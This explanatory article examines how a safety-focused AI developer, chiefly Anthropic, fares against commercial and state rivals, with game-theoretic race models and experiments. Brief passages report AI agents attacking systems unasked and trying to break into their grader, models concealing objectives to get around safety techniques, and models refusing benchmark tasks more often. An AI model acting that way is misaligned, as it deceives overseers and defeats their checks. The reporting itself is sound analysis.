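# How a safety-focused AI developer fares against powerful rivals

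## The developer, its rivals and what is at stake

A safety-focused AI developer builds advanced artificial intelligence and says that reducing AI's dangers is one of its main purposes. The best-known example is Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. Former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021. Other companies compete with such a developer, foreign states want the technology for themselves, and the developer's own government may distrust it or want to direct it. People who follow the industry disagree about whether such a developer can keep its place under these pressures, and whether it would still be safety-focused if it did.

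### Who counts as safety-focused

A safety-focused AI developer has three features: it says that advanced AI may be catastrophic, it builds advanced AI anyway, and it gives up some speed, money or capability to take precautions. Without the second feature, the definition would include research institutes and campaign groups. The third matters most because warnings are easy to give, and a company that warned of catastrophe but never gave anything up because of it would be using the warning as advertising.

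Anthropic clearly has the first two. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when the company applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, it told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The application, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), describes a legal duty to weigh stockholders' financial interests against a public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) explains why Anthropic builds AI at all, arguing that abstaining would forgo the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers, while building too fast would be reckless. Amodei wants a "middle way" in which a careful company succeeds commercially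 and its competitors have to match its care, which he calls a race to the top.

The third feature is the disputed one. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, publicly asked what sort of company Anthropic was, and Amodei answered him at length. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the company actions each man cited. Amodei's list includes support for a Californian AI safety law, very strict filters against biological misuse, a delay to the Mythos model, a refusal to sell to companies based in China and a clash with the US Department of War. Calvin's includes $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a revised safety policy that dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk.

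Both lists can be accurate. Mowshowitz, an independent commentator who is often critical of the company, accepts that the items on Amodei's list required Anthropic to give up a good deal, but he thinks other considerations forced its decision in several cases. A precaution the company would have taken anyway, for instance to avoid a lawsuit, is weak evidence of its priorities. Still, Anthropic meets the low standard of having given up something for safety.

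Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, gave the leading models 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and biology, and found that safety filters lowered the overall scores of the best Anthropic and OpenAI models. A Google model came first in biology, probably because the other two companies' models refused more often. Since OpenAI has this disadvantage too, it does not by itself set a safety-focused developer apart.

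OpenAI fit the definition when it was founded in 2015. Earlier that year, co-founder Sam Altman had written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and the founders gave up the ordinary way of raising capital by setting up a non-profit. Google DeepMind fits only in part. It has long employed safety researchers, and in 2023 its co-founder Demis Hassabis, like Altman and Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But its parent company, which exists to sell advertising, software and computing, sets its budget. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, fits most closely on paper, because it plans to build a safe superintelligence with no commercial products along the way. Forgoing that revenue is a real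 cost, but outsiders have much less conduct to judge the company by.

None of this shows that a developer is "well-intentioned", because outsiders cannot observe motives, and a company that only wanted customers, recruits and lenient regulators would have every reason to describe itself in the same words. Sincerity would not settle the matter either. Karpf (2026) accepts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei means what he writes, but argues that the concern still "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Karpf says that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale of shares, and that the regulation he proposes would benefit Anthropic. Amodei concedes that a critic could find an ulterior motive behind each of his costly decisions, and rests his case on the record as a whole. Both therefore argue from conduct, which is the only evidence outsiders have.

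### What it takes to build a frontier model

"Frontier" refers to the most capable AI systems at a given time, and to the few developers able to build them. A frontier language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a huge collection of numbers, called the model weights. The model gains its abilities through training, without anyone programming them by hand. The weights start out random. The developer's computers feed the model a passage of text, have it predict what comes next, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. They repeat this over trillions of words. In later stages, the developer gives the model tasks, such as repairing a program, and reinforces whatever led to success.

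All this takes hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, plus buildings and electricity to run them, which the industry calls "compute". *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Serving customers takes compute too. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because it had run out of capacity. The third ingredient is staff. Few people have trained models at this scale, and Karpf mentions pay offers of eight or nine figures for the top engineers.

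All the spending goes towards producing a model's weights, which are stored as a file. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without its developer's permission and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Some developers, including Moonshot, publish their weights so that other organisations can host and modify the model on their own machines. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their leading models secret, and anyone who stole them would avoid the whole cost of training.

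Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, and no others. This is difficult because training reinforces behaviour that scores well, and a model can score well for reasons nobody wanted. Amodei describes an incident in 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) attacked computer systems without being asked to, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. He adds that similar but milder incidents have happened at Anthropic. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment may decline as a result.

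### What rivals can do

The developer's nearest rivals are other companies. A competitor can train a better model or sell a comparable one for less. It can copy published research and product features. It can also gain some of a stronger model's abilities through distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's outputs, without access to the weights. Competitors can also hire away staff, as Meta did in 2025 when it recruited Daniel Gross, then chief executive of Safe Superintelligence.

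A foreign state can do much of this through its own companies by providing subsidies, energy and chips. Its intelligence services can also steal model weights, recruit an insider, or sabotage a training run or data centre. A government that expects AI to decide the balance of power may regard a foreign laboratory as a military threat, even if the laboratory's founders say they want to benefit humanity.

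The home government has legal power over the developer. It can regulate what the company builds or sells, refuse to buy from it, press others not to buy, compel it to work for the state, or take it over. Anthropic has already faced some of these measures. In February 2026 President Trump said that he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. The Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan counts possible nationalisation among the political risks Anthropic faces. But the developer can't simply treat the government as an opponent, because the government is probably its only effective protector against a determined foreign intelligence service.

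### Why a small lead might matter

A lead of a few months brings some extra sales in most industries, but it might matter far more in AI because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their more capable successors.

A toy model makes the reasoning exact. Let $A$ stand for how good a developer's systems are at AI research, and suppose that it grows at the rate

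$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^p$$

where $c$ is a constant and $p$ expresses how strongly present ability feeds further progress. Now put a follower on exactly the same path, $d$ months behind. If $p = 0$, the systems contribute nothing to their own improvement, and the leader's advantage is a fixed amount, $cd$, which matters less and less as both improve. If $p = 1$, growth is exponential and the leader stays ahead by a fixed ratio, $e^{cd}$. If $p$ is above 1, growth keeps speeding up towards some date $T$ at which the equation runs off to infinity. With $p = 2$ the leader's ability is $(T-t+d)/(T-t)$ times the follower's. A three-month lead is then worth 25% a year before $T$, a factor of two at three months before, and a factor of four at one month before. The lead in months never changed.

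Real systems do not reach infinity. Chips, electricity and the time that experiments take limit $p$, and a follower can shorten $d$ by copying, hiring or stealing. But if $p$ stays above 1 for long enough, a modest lead could grow into a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. Rivals might therefore react to a laboratory as they would to an arms programme. The possibility also means that a developer gives up more by taking any precaution that slows it down.

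The process has begun, but nobody can determine $p$ from the evidence so far. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. In Mowshowitz's reading of the share prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to close this loop, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none reached the standard the group expects of an employee. The process also raises a safety concern, because Anthropic's models increasingly do its safety research. Nolan quotes the company's warning to investors that misaligned behaviour "could undermine that work".

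### Staying in and staying safety-focused

Whether a developer stays in the contest is a separate question from whether it stays safety-focused. Its capability, customers and compute are evidence on the first question. The evidence on the second is what it gives up when a precaution conflicts with its competitive position. A company could top every ranking after dropping the precautions that were its reason for existing, or keep them all and have no influence on how anyone else builds AI.

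In his reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei says the race to the top works far better when the company running it is at the frontier. That may be true, but the same reasoning can excuse almost any concession that protects the company's position. Calvin's list includes an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better.

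### The contest in December 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead in early December 2026, and which one is first depends on the test. Artificial Analysis (2026), a testing firm, compiles an Intelligence Index from nine sets of tasks, with equal weight on knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. On 27 October Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58 points, one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google took first place a day later with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By 17 November Anthropic was first again with Claude Fable 5.2, and GPT-6.2 Astra was second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Neon entered in third place the next day with 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). The lead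 also changes often on Epoch AI's own index, where no model since GPT-4 in 2023 has stayed first for much more than three months.

Other tests have different leaders. On the professional tasks that Kan and colleagues set, GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 19.3%, Fable 5.2 has 16.4%, and Google's best model is fifth with 10.9%. Google does much better on Arena, a site where people vote on competing models' answers. Its Gemini 4 models held the top three places in Arena's text ranking on 22 November, while Fable 5.2 led the agent ranking, according to 杨 (2026), *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*, on the Chinese site DoNews. Safe Superintelligence is not among the leaders on any of these lists.

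Chinese developers come next, but estimates of how far behind they are differ. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December the best model with public weights, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on a long-run index, against 368 for Fable 5.2. An earlier Claude model had matched Kimi's score 93 days before. Epoch AI put the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record. The choice of test probably explains some of the variation. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October so that most of it relied on private questions or answers, the gap between the best closed and open-weight models grew from 3 points to 12. Developers of open models may have been tuning them to the public questions,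 though the firm also changed some of the skills it tests.

These rankings cover only models that the companies have shown to outsiders. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true gaps could be larger or smaller than these figures.

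## Models of why competition erodes safety

Closely matched companies have a reason to cut precautions even if none of them wants a disaster. A company that spends time or money on a precaution its rivals drop may fall behind, so all of them may end up dropping it in a race to the bottom. Economists and AI researchers have built small mathematical models to study how much safety such a race destroys and whether one careful company changes the result. The models use invented units, so their percentages can be used to compare situations but not to forecast outcomes.

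### A race with a single winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, and much of the later work builds on this model. Each team receives a random capability $c$, with every value between 0 and $\mu$ equally likely, and then picks a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is $c - s$. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

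Each unit of safety therefore reduces a team's speed by one unit. The number $\mu$ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When $\mu$ is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, and a team gains little by neglecting safety.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e = 0$ the team does not mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity can come from distrust as well as from greed or dislike. A developer that builds AI because it distrusts the other builders, as Amodei distrusts authoritarian powers, has a high $e$ towards them.

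Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own. This equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

Take the case in which nobody knows any team's capability, their own included. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability $1/n$. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $s$ to it and losing is worth $s(1-e)$, so the cut brings an expected gain of $\varepsilon s e/\mu$. The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, which costs it $\varepsilon$ in the $1/n$ of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams go on cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the cost:

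$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or $s = 1$ if the formula gives more than 1. Two teams with $e = 1$ and $\mu = 1.5$ settle at a safety of 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25%.

Now let each team know its own capability $x$ but not its rivals'. The same balancing of gain and cost gives $se(n-1) = x(1-s')$, where $s'$ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is

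$$s(x) = \frac{x}{e(n-1)+1}$$

again with a maximum of 1. With two teams and $e = 1$, a team's safety is half its capability. The more capable team always wins. The higher of two random draws between 0 and 1.5 averages 1, so the winner's safety averages 0.5 and the risk is 50%.

When all capabilities are public, only the gap $\Delta$ between the best team and the runner-up matters. The runner-up can win by choosing a safety just below $s - \Delta$, which is worth about $s - \Delta$ to it. Letting the leader win is worth $s(1-e)$. The leader is safe from this only if the second amount is at least as large as the first, so it can keep a safety of

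$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

and no more. The gap between two teams averages 0.5 when $\mu = 1.5$. But safety cannot exceed 1, so part of a very large lead buys nothing, and with $e = 1$ the average safety comes to 0.48 and the risk to about 52%.

Lower enmity and more teams change the risk of disaster as follows, with $\mu$ still at 1.5.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
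|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Enmity between teams greatly affects safety, which is why people have proposed that developers share the winnings. More surprisingly, teams are always safest when they don't know their own or each other's capabilities. Such a team has to pick one level of safety for every situation it might be in, without knowing whether cutting safety would change the outcome. A team that knows it is weak knows it will probably lose. It would seldom face the danger of its own AI, so it has little reason not to cut safety, and when all the teams are weak, one of them wins with few precautions. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. More than half of the two-team races at $\mu = 1.5$ have a capability gap below 0.5,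 and at $e = 1$ the leader in such a race keeps less than half of full safety.

Whether private or public knowledge is worse depends on the model's parameters. When skill matters a great deal, public knowledge can be worse, because teams are rarely all weak at once but two of them can still be close in skill. At $\mu = 5$, with two teams and $e = 1$, the risk is about 5% with private knowledge and 19% with public. Extra teams can also lower the risk when knowledge is private and skill matters. At $\mu = 5$ and $e = 0.5$, going from two teams to five lowers it from 3% to about 1.3%, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

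Frontier companies are somewhere between private and public knowledge, because the test rankings leave out unreleased models.

### A leader that refuses to cut

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, every team can cut precautions whenever doing so benefits it. A safety-focused developer might instead commit to complete safety. They did not analyze this case, but the rules of their model are enough to work it out.

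Suppose two teams' capabilities are public and the leader credibly commits to full safety, $s = 1$. A rival that is $\Delta$ behind can overtake by choosing a safety level just under $1 - \Delta$. Overtaking is worth about $1 - \Delta$ to the rival, and letting the leader win is worth $1 - e$, so the rival overtakes only if $\Delta < e$. When the gap is larger than $e$, the leader wins with full safety, as it would have without the commitment. When the gap is smaller, the leader loses the race, and the risk of disaster is $\Delta$ instead of the $1 - \Delta/e$ it would have been without the commitment.

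| Enmity | Gap | Risk, ordinary race | Risk, bound leader | Leader's payoff, ordinary race | Leader's payoff, bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 90% | 10% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% | 30% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 20% | 80% | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 80% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 60% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 40% | 30% | 0.60 | 0.35 |
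| 0.5 | 0.4 | 20% | 40% | 0.80 | 0.30 |

The promise lowers the risk whenever $\Delta$ is below $e/(1+e)$, so it works best in a close race. Without it, the leader in a close race has to give up nearly all its safety to stay in front. If the leader is bound by the promise, the rival can overtake by cutting its own safety by only slightly more than the gap. The promise raises the risk when the leader is well ahead but not quite out of reach, because the rival then has to cut a great deal of safety to overtake and still finds it worthwhile.

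Averaged over all the gaps that arise at $\mu = 1.5$, binding the leader reduces the risk from 52% to 37% at $e = 1$, and from 30% to 13% at $e = 0.5$. At $e = 1$, the bound leader loses 89% of the races and its average payoff drops from 0.48 to 0.11. At $e = 0.5$, it loses 56% of them, but its payoff drops only from 0.70 to 0.66, because it gets half the value of a rival's success and there are fewer disasters. Being careful therefore reduces the payoff only slightly for a developer that mainly wants the technology to turn out well, but sharply for one that regards a rival's victory as a catastrophe.

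The "I'd win anyway" reasoning fails once a third team joins the race, and the frontier has at least three. With the runner-up 0.3 behind the leader, a third team 0.1 behind the runner-up, and $e = 1$, the risk in an ordinary race is 70%. If the leader binds itself, the other two race each other for first place, the runner-up can keep a safety of only 0.1, and the risk rises to 90%. One developer's restraint helps only if the remaining competitors are not closely matched.

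In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) uses a different model and is similarly cautious about what one company can achieve by slowing down alone. Three companies choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable, during the period in which AI takes over AI research. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. Gan assumes that racing companies get through the period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, figures taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A common rule on this use of computing power lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to about 4%. If a single company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

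Gan also tries to separate two reasons for racing: each company wants to arrive first, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. Removing only the contest for first place closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, or 69% if the full-speed risk is 25%. In both cases, the contest accounts for less of the gap if the other problem is removed first. Still, the results suggest that making companies pay for the danger they cause would not be enough while so much depends on winning.

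### Careless habits that spread

In the models so far, each company works out its best move in advance. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) assume instead that developers copy whoever is doing well. They also split the race into rounds, and in each round a developer works either safely or unsafely. Working safely costs $c$ and moves the developer one step forward. Working unsafely is free and moves it $v$ steps, with $v$ above 1 (this speed is $s$ in the paper). The developers divide a market worth $b$ per round in proportion to their speed, and the first to complete $W$ steps wins a large prize $B$.

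*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) gives the simplest version of the payoffs per round. The numbers in brackets are for $b = 4$, $c = 1$ and $v = 1.5$.

| Own choice | Opponent plays safe | Opponent plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | b/2 − c (1) | b/(v+1) − c (0.6) |
| Unsafe | vb/(v+1) (2.4) | b/2 (2) |

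Unsafe play earns more in every round, whatever the opponent does, but a player who was always unsafe has a probability $p$ of suffering a disaster and losing everything. In a short race, the prize is much larger than the income from each round, and two comparisons determine the outcome.

The players as a group do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe when

$$\frac{B}{2W} > (1-p)\frac{vB}{2W}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > 1 - \frac{1}{v}$$

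The $v$ on the right is there because unsafe players collect the prize sooner. But a player who might meet either type of opponent has to think about more than that. An unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize, and a safe player who meets an unsafe one gets none of it. If both types of opponent are equally likely, safe play pays better only when

$$\frac{B}{2W} > (1-p)\left(\frac{vB}{W} + \frac{vB}{2W}\right), \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > 1 - \frac{1}{3v}$$

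Between the two thresholds, everyone would be better off if all played safe, but unsafe play still spreads. With $v = 1.5$, this range runs from a 33% to a 78% chance of disaster. With five players, its upper end rises to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to contain someone who cuts corners and wins.

Han and colleagues count unsafe play as the better outcome for the group when the risk of disaster is below 33%. Their group consists only of the developers, however, and a disaster in the basic model harms only the developer who was careless. If outsiders could also be hurt, safety would become the better outcome at a lower level of risk, and individual and group interests would conflict over a wider range of risks.

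A player who starts safe and then copies its opponent's last move can sustain cooperation in many repeated games. This kind of retaliation fails in a short race, because the opponent is already ahead by the time the copying starts and wins the prize. In the later paper, Han and colleagues found that punishment can work if it affects speed directly. When a safe player can halt an unsafe one, even if it must also halt itself, safe play spreads through the whole range of conflict.

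Safe play does much better in long races, where the prize is so distant that income from each round matters more. When the risk is low, players in these races may even be more careful than their joint interest requires. Believing that the decisive moment is close can therefore in itself make developers less careful. The structure of the market matters too. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, ran the game on simulated networks of 100 to about 1,000 players and found much less unsafe play where a few players had far more connections than the rest. A regular grid, where everyone had the same number of neighbours, made hardly any difference. At the frontier, a handful of companies all compete with one another, which looks more like the original model than like a large uneven network.

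### People and language models in the same game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of this game for money. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company against one other person, with the round payoffs of 1, 0.6, 2.4 and 2 given above. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last, and the player in front won 100 units, worth £2. The winner could then lose everything, with a probability that rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

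Participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the other groups. With a maximum risk of 60%, two players who were always unsafe could expect 27 units each, less than half the 59 units each that two always-safe players could expect. With a maximum risk of 90%, the expected payoff for two always-unsafe players falls to 7 units each.

The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no difference, and participants' taste for gambling, measured in a separate task, did not predict how they played. When the researchers explored the data afterwards, the clearest pattern they found was imitation. The odds that a participant would play unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just done so.

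The study's evidence that falling behind causes carelessness, the effect in its title, is weaker than its evidence that carelessness is contagious. After a round in which both players had been safe, those who were further behind were more likely to turn unsafe, but the result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis ($p = 0.048$) and not significant in another ($p = 0.11$). Among participants who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimate pointed slightly the other way. Because every participant had a rival, the experiment also cannot show how much of the carelessness came from competition. Participants might have taken the faster, better-paid option without a rival too.

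Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same two-player game, with 60 players' records for each model. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for its Claude Opus 5 and 54% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People chose unsafely 56% of the time, but they varied far more from one another than copies of any one model did. Opus 5 almost always chose unsafely when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high.

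These figures should not be read as a ranking of the models' safety, let alone the companies'. Telling a model in its instructions that it was playing a cautious or a daring executive moved its share of unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points. The models may also not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested the comprehension of another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. They also ran races with three to five players using the two OpenAI models, and unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of competitors. If a company lets AI agents make decisions about speed and risk, a sentence in their instructions may affect those decisions more than the incentives do.

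### Where the assumptions give way

All these games treat safety purely as a disadvantage to the developer, but in real markets it often helps to attract customers. Carmakers, for example, advertise crash protection. An AI company whose model ignores instructions or leaks its customers' data will lose business, so competition pushes it to fix those faults. Allan Dafoe, a researcher in AI governance, agrees that competition rewards safety of this kind. He suggests reserving the word "safety" for the measures that remain once a developer has taken all those that also improve its performance. These include the filters against biological misuse that lower some models' test scores.

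With this definition, it is almost true by construction that competition neglects safety. What matters then is how large the residual is. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, let a fraction $k$ of every unit of safety pay for itself in better performance, so that a team's score is $c - (1-k)s$. With no information, equilibrium safety becomes

$$s = \frac{\mu}{(1-k)en}$$

For two teams with $e = 1$ and $\mu = 1.5$, a $k$ of one quarter lowers the risk from 25% to zero. For five teams, the same $k$ lowers it only from 70% to 60%. Nobody has measured $k$ for frontier AI, and it may not stay constant. Customers already want reliable chatbots, but until something goes wrong, few may pay for precautions against a model that conceals its aims.

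Another disagreement is over who bears the disaster. Competition can be harmful even when a careless developer hurts only itself. In the game that Han and colleagues designed, the disaster hits only the careless player, yet unsafe play still spreads. Raising one player's chance of winning lowers another's, so players put more into winning than is good for them jointly. When Han and colleagues let the disaster take away the careful player's earnings too, the thresholds for a short race did not change. But this test was mild, because a careful player who has lost the race has only small earnings left to lose.

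*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason why the threat of a disaster that destroys everyone might not restrain developers. A company deciding whether to go first compares going first with coming second. If a rival will build the dangerous system anyway, the company faces the same risk of catastrophe either way, so that risk doesn't affect its choice, however terrible the catastrophe would be. The argument holds only if the danger is equal whoever wins. It fails in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where the winner's own precautions determine the risk, and for any developer that believes it would be more careful than its rivals.

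*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops the last assumption, that there is a finish line. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, and can pause and restart. Safety research advances at a constant speed $g$, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm is level with safety research or behind it. When that firm is ahead, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate $\alpha$ and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate $\beta$.

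In this model, selfish firms can restrain each other without any agreement. They race if the risk is low. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firm in front pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, either pattern can be an equilibrium, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other. In the simple case, the risk is the same however far the firms get ahead of safety research. Two firms that start level with safety research then earn more by both keeping pace with it than by both racing if the yearly rate of disaster is at least $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. For example, if joint progress at full speed would raise profits by 10% a year ($\alpha-\beta=0.1$) and safety research moves at half that speed ($g=0.5$), the threshold is 5% a year. Below that threshold the firms would race, even though the risk could still be far higher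 than the public would accept. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about the harm to society would slow down more readily, which gives a safety-focused developer some influence that the single-winner models leave out.

Their result on secrecy conflicts with the 2013 result. When a firm can hide new capabilities for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues found ignorance safest because the teams in their model choose once and cannot react to each other. Firms that can see a rival speeding up and respond have less to fear from slowing down.

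## The argument that a careful developer should take part

In the race models, an extra competitor usually adds danger. Take the case that Armstrong and colleagues describe in which no team knows any capability, with $e = 1$ and $\mu = 1.5$. A third team raises the risk of disaster from 25% to 50%. A developer that joins the race for the sake of safety therefore has to explain why its own entry is different. Anthropic's explanation comes down to four premises:

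1. Somebody will build powerful AI, whoever abstains.
2. A careful developer at the frontier makes the outcome safer.
3. That developer adds less danger by speeding up the field than it removes.
4. It will stay careful.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If the developer becomes careless, for instance, it has only added another competitor to the race. The hope of a safer outcome rests largely on rivals copying good practice. Even CA23 (2026), whose *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* is a long and mostly hostile critique, accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' habits.

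### From cautious entrant to front-runner

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the founders started the company because they thought AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and were not confident that it would go well. The company's strategy has since changed, according to *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) by Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and resigned about two years later. He writes that the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to think it desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement.

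Anthropic's early caution delayed the release of Claude, which was working in 2022 but did not come out until March 2023, four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Some early investors believed that Anthropic had committed to not pushing the frontier. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who looked at this question before joining the company, infers from the sacrifices Anthropic made that its reluctance was sincere. In his view, giving up a sincere reluctance is different from breaking a promise, but if Anthropic did make a promise, breaking it is a reason to trust the company's later ones less.

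Kouteiheika, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, quotes a company text that describes Anthropic's whole strategy as "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is "coming regardless", Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to others. Amodei's September 2026 essay put the same thought in terms of authoritarian powers. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), went further and made the claim on which the argument depends, that a company run this way could make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist. He rejects the idea that AI is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, arguing that the odds depend on who builds the systems and how. He also concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

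### Would somebody build it anyway?

The claim that somebody will build powerful AI anyway has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that no single company could prevent it by staying out. The strong version is that nothing could prevent it, even companies and governments acting together.

The record supports the weak version of the argument, that AI development would continue without the careful developer. When Anthropic held Claude back, the public got a chatbot from OpenAI instead. If Anthropic closed, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers some months behind them would still have the means and motive to continue.

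The strong version is much harder to defend. Karpf denies that anything about AI's future is inevitable, because technologies develop in whatever direction is profitable and regulation can change what is profitable. A determined government could also find the huge data centres that frontier training needs. Carlsmith says there is a clear solution in principle, which he calls capability restraint: coordination and enforcement that stop everyone from building superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but only infeasibility bears on whether AI is inevitable. He thinks a halt undesirable because AI has great benefits, authoritarian states must not build it first, and safe development is possible, all of which could be true even if a halt were feasible.

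Amodei can't use the strong version of the argument, that nothing could affect the timing of powerful AI, because he is campaigning for laws to slow the field down, which would then be pointless. His position requires that one company achieves little by abstaining, while companies and governments could achieve a lot by acting together. Those claims are consistent, but they make it crucial that other developers are willing to cooperate.

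Some rivals sounded more willing to slow down in 2026 than before. Karpf notes that Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that racing towards recursive self-improvement was risky, and Fortune (2026) reports that he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company. Such statements are easy to make, and none of these companies has left the race. Still, they cast doubt on one justification for taking part, that the competition would go at full speed whatever happened.

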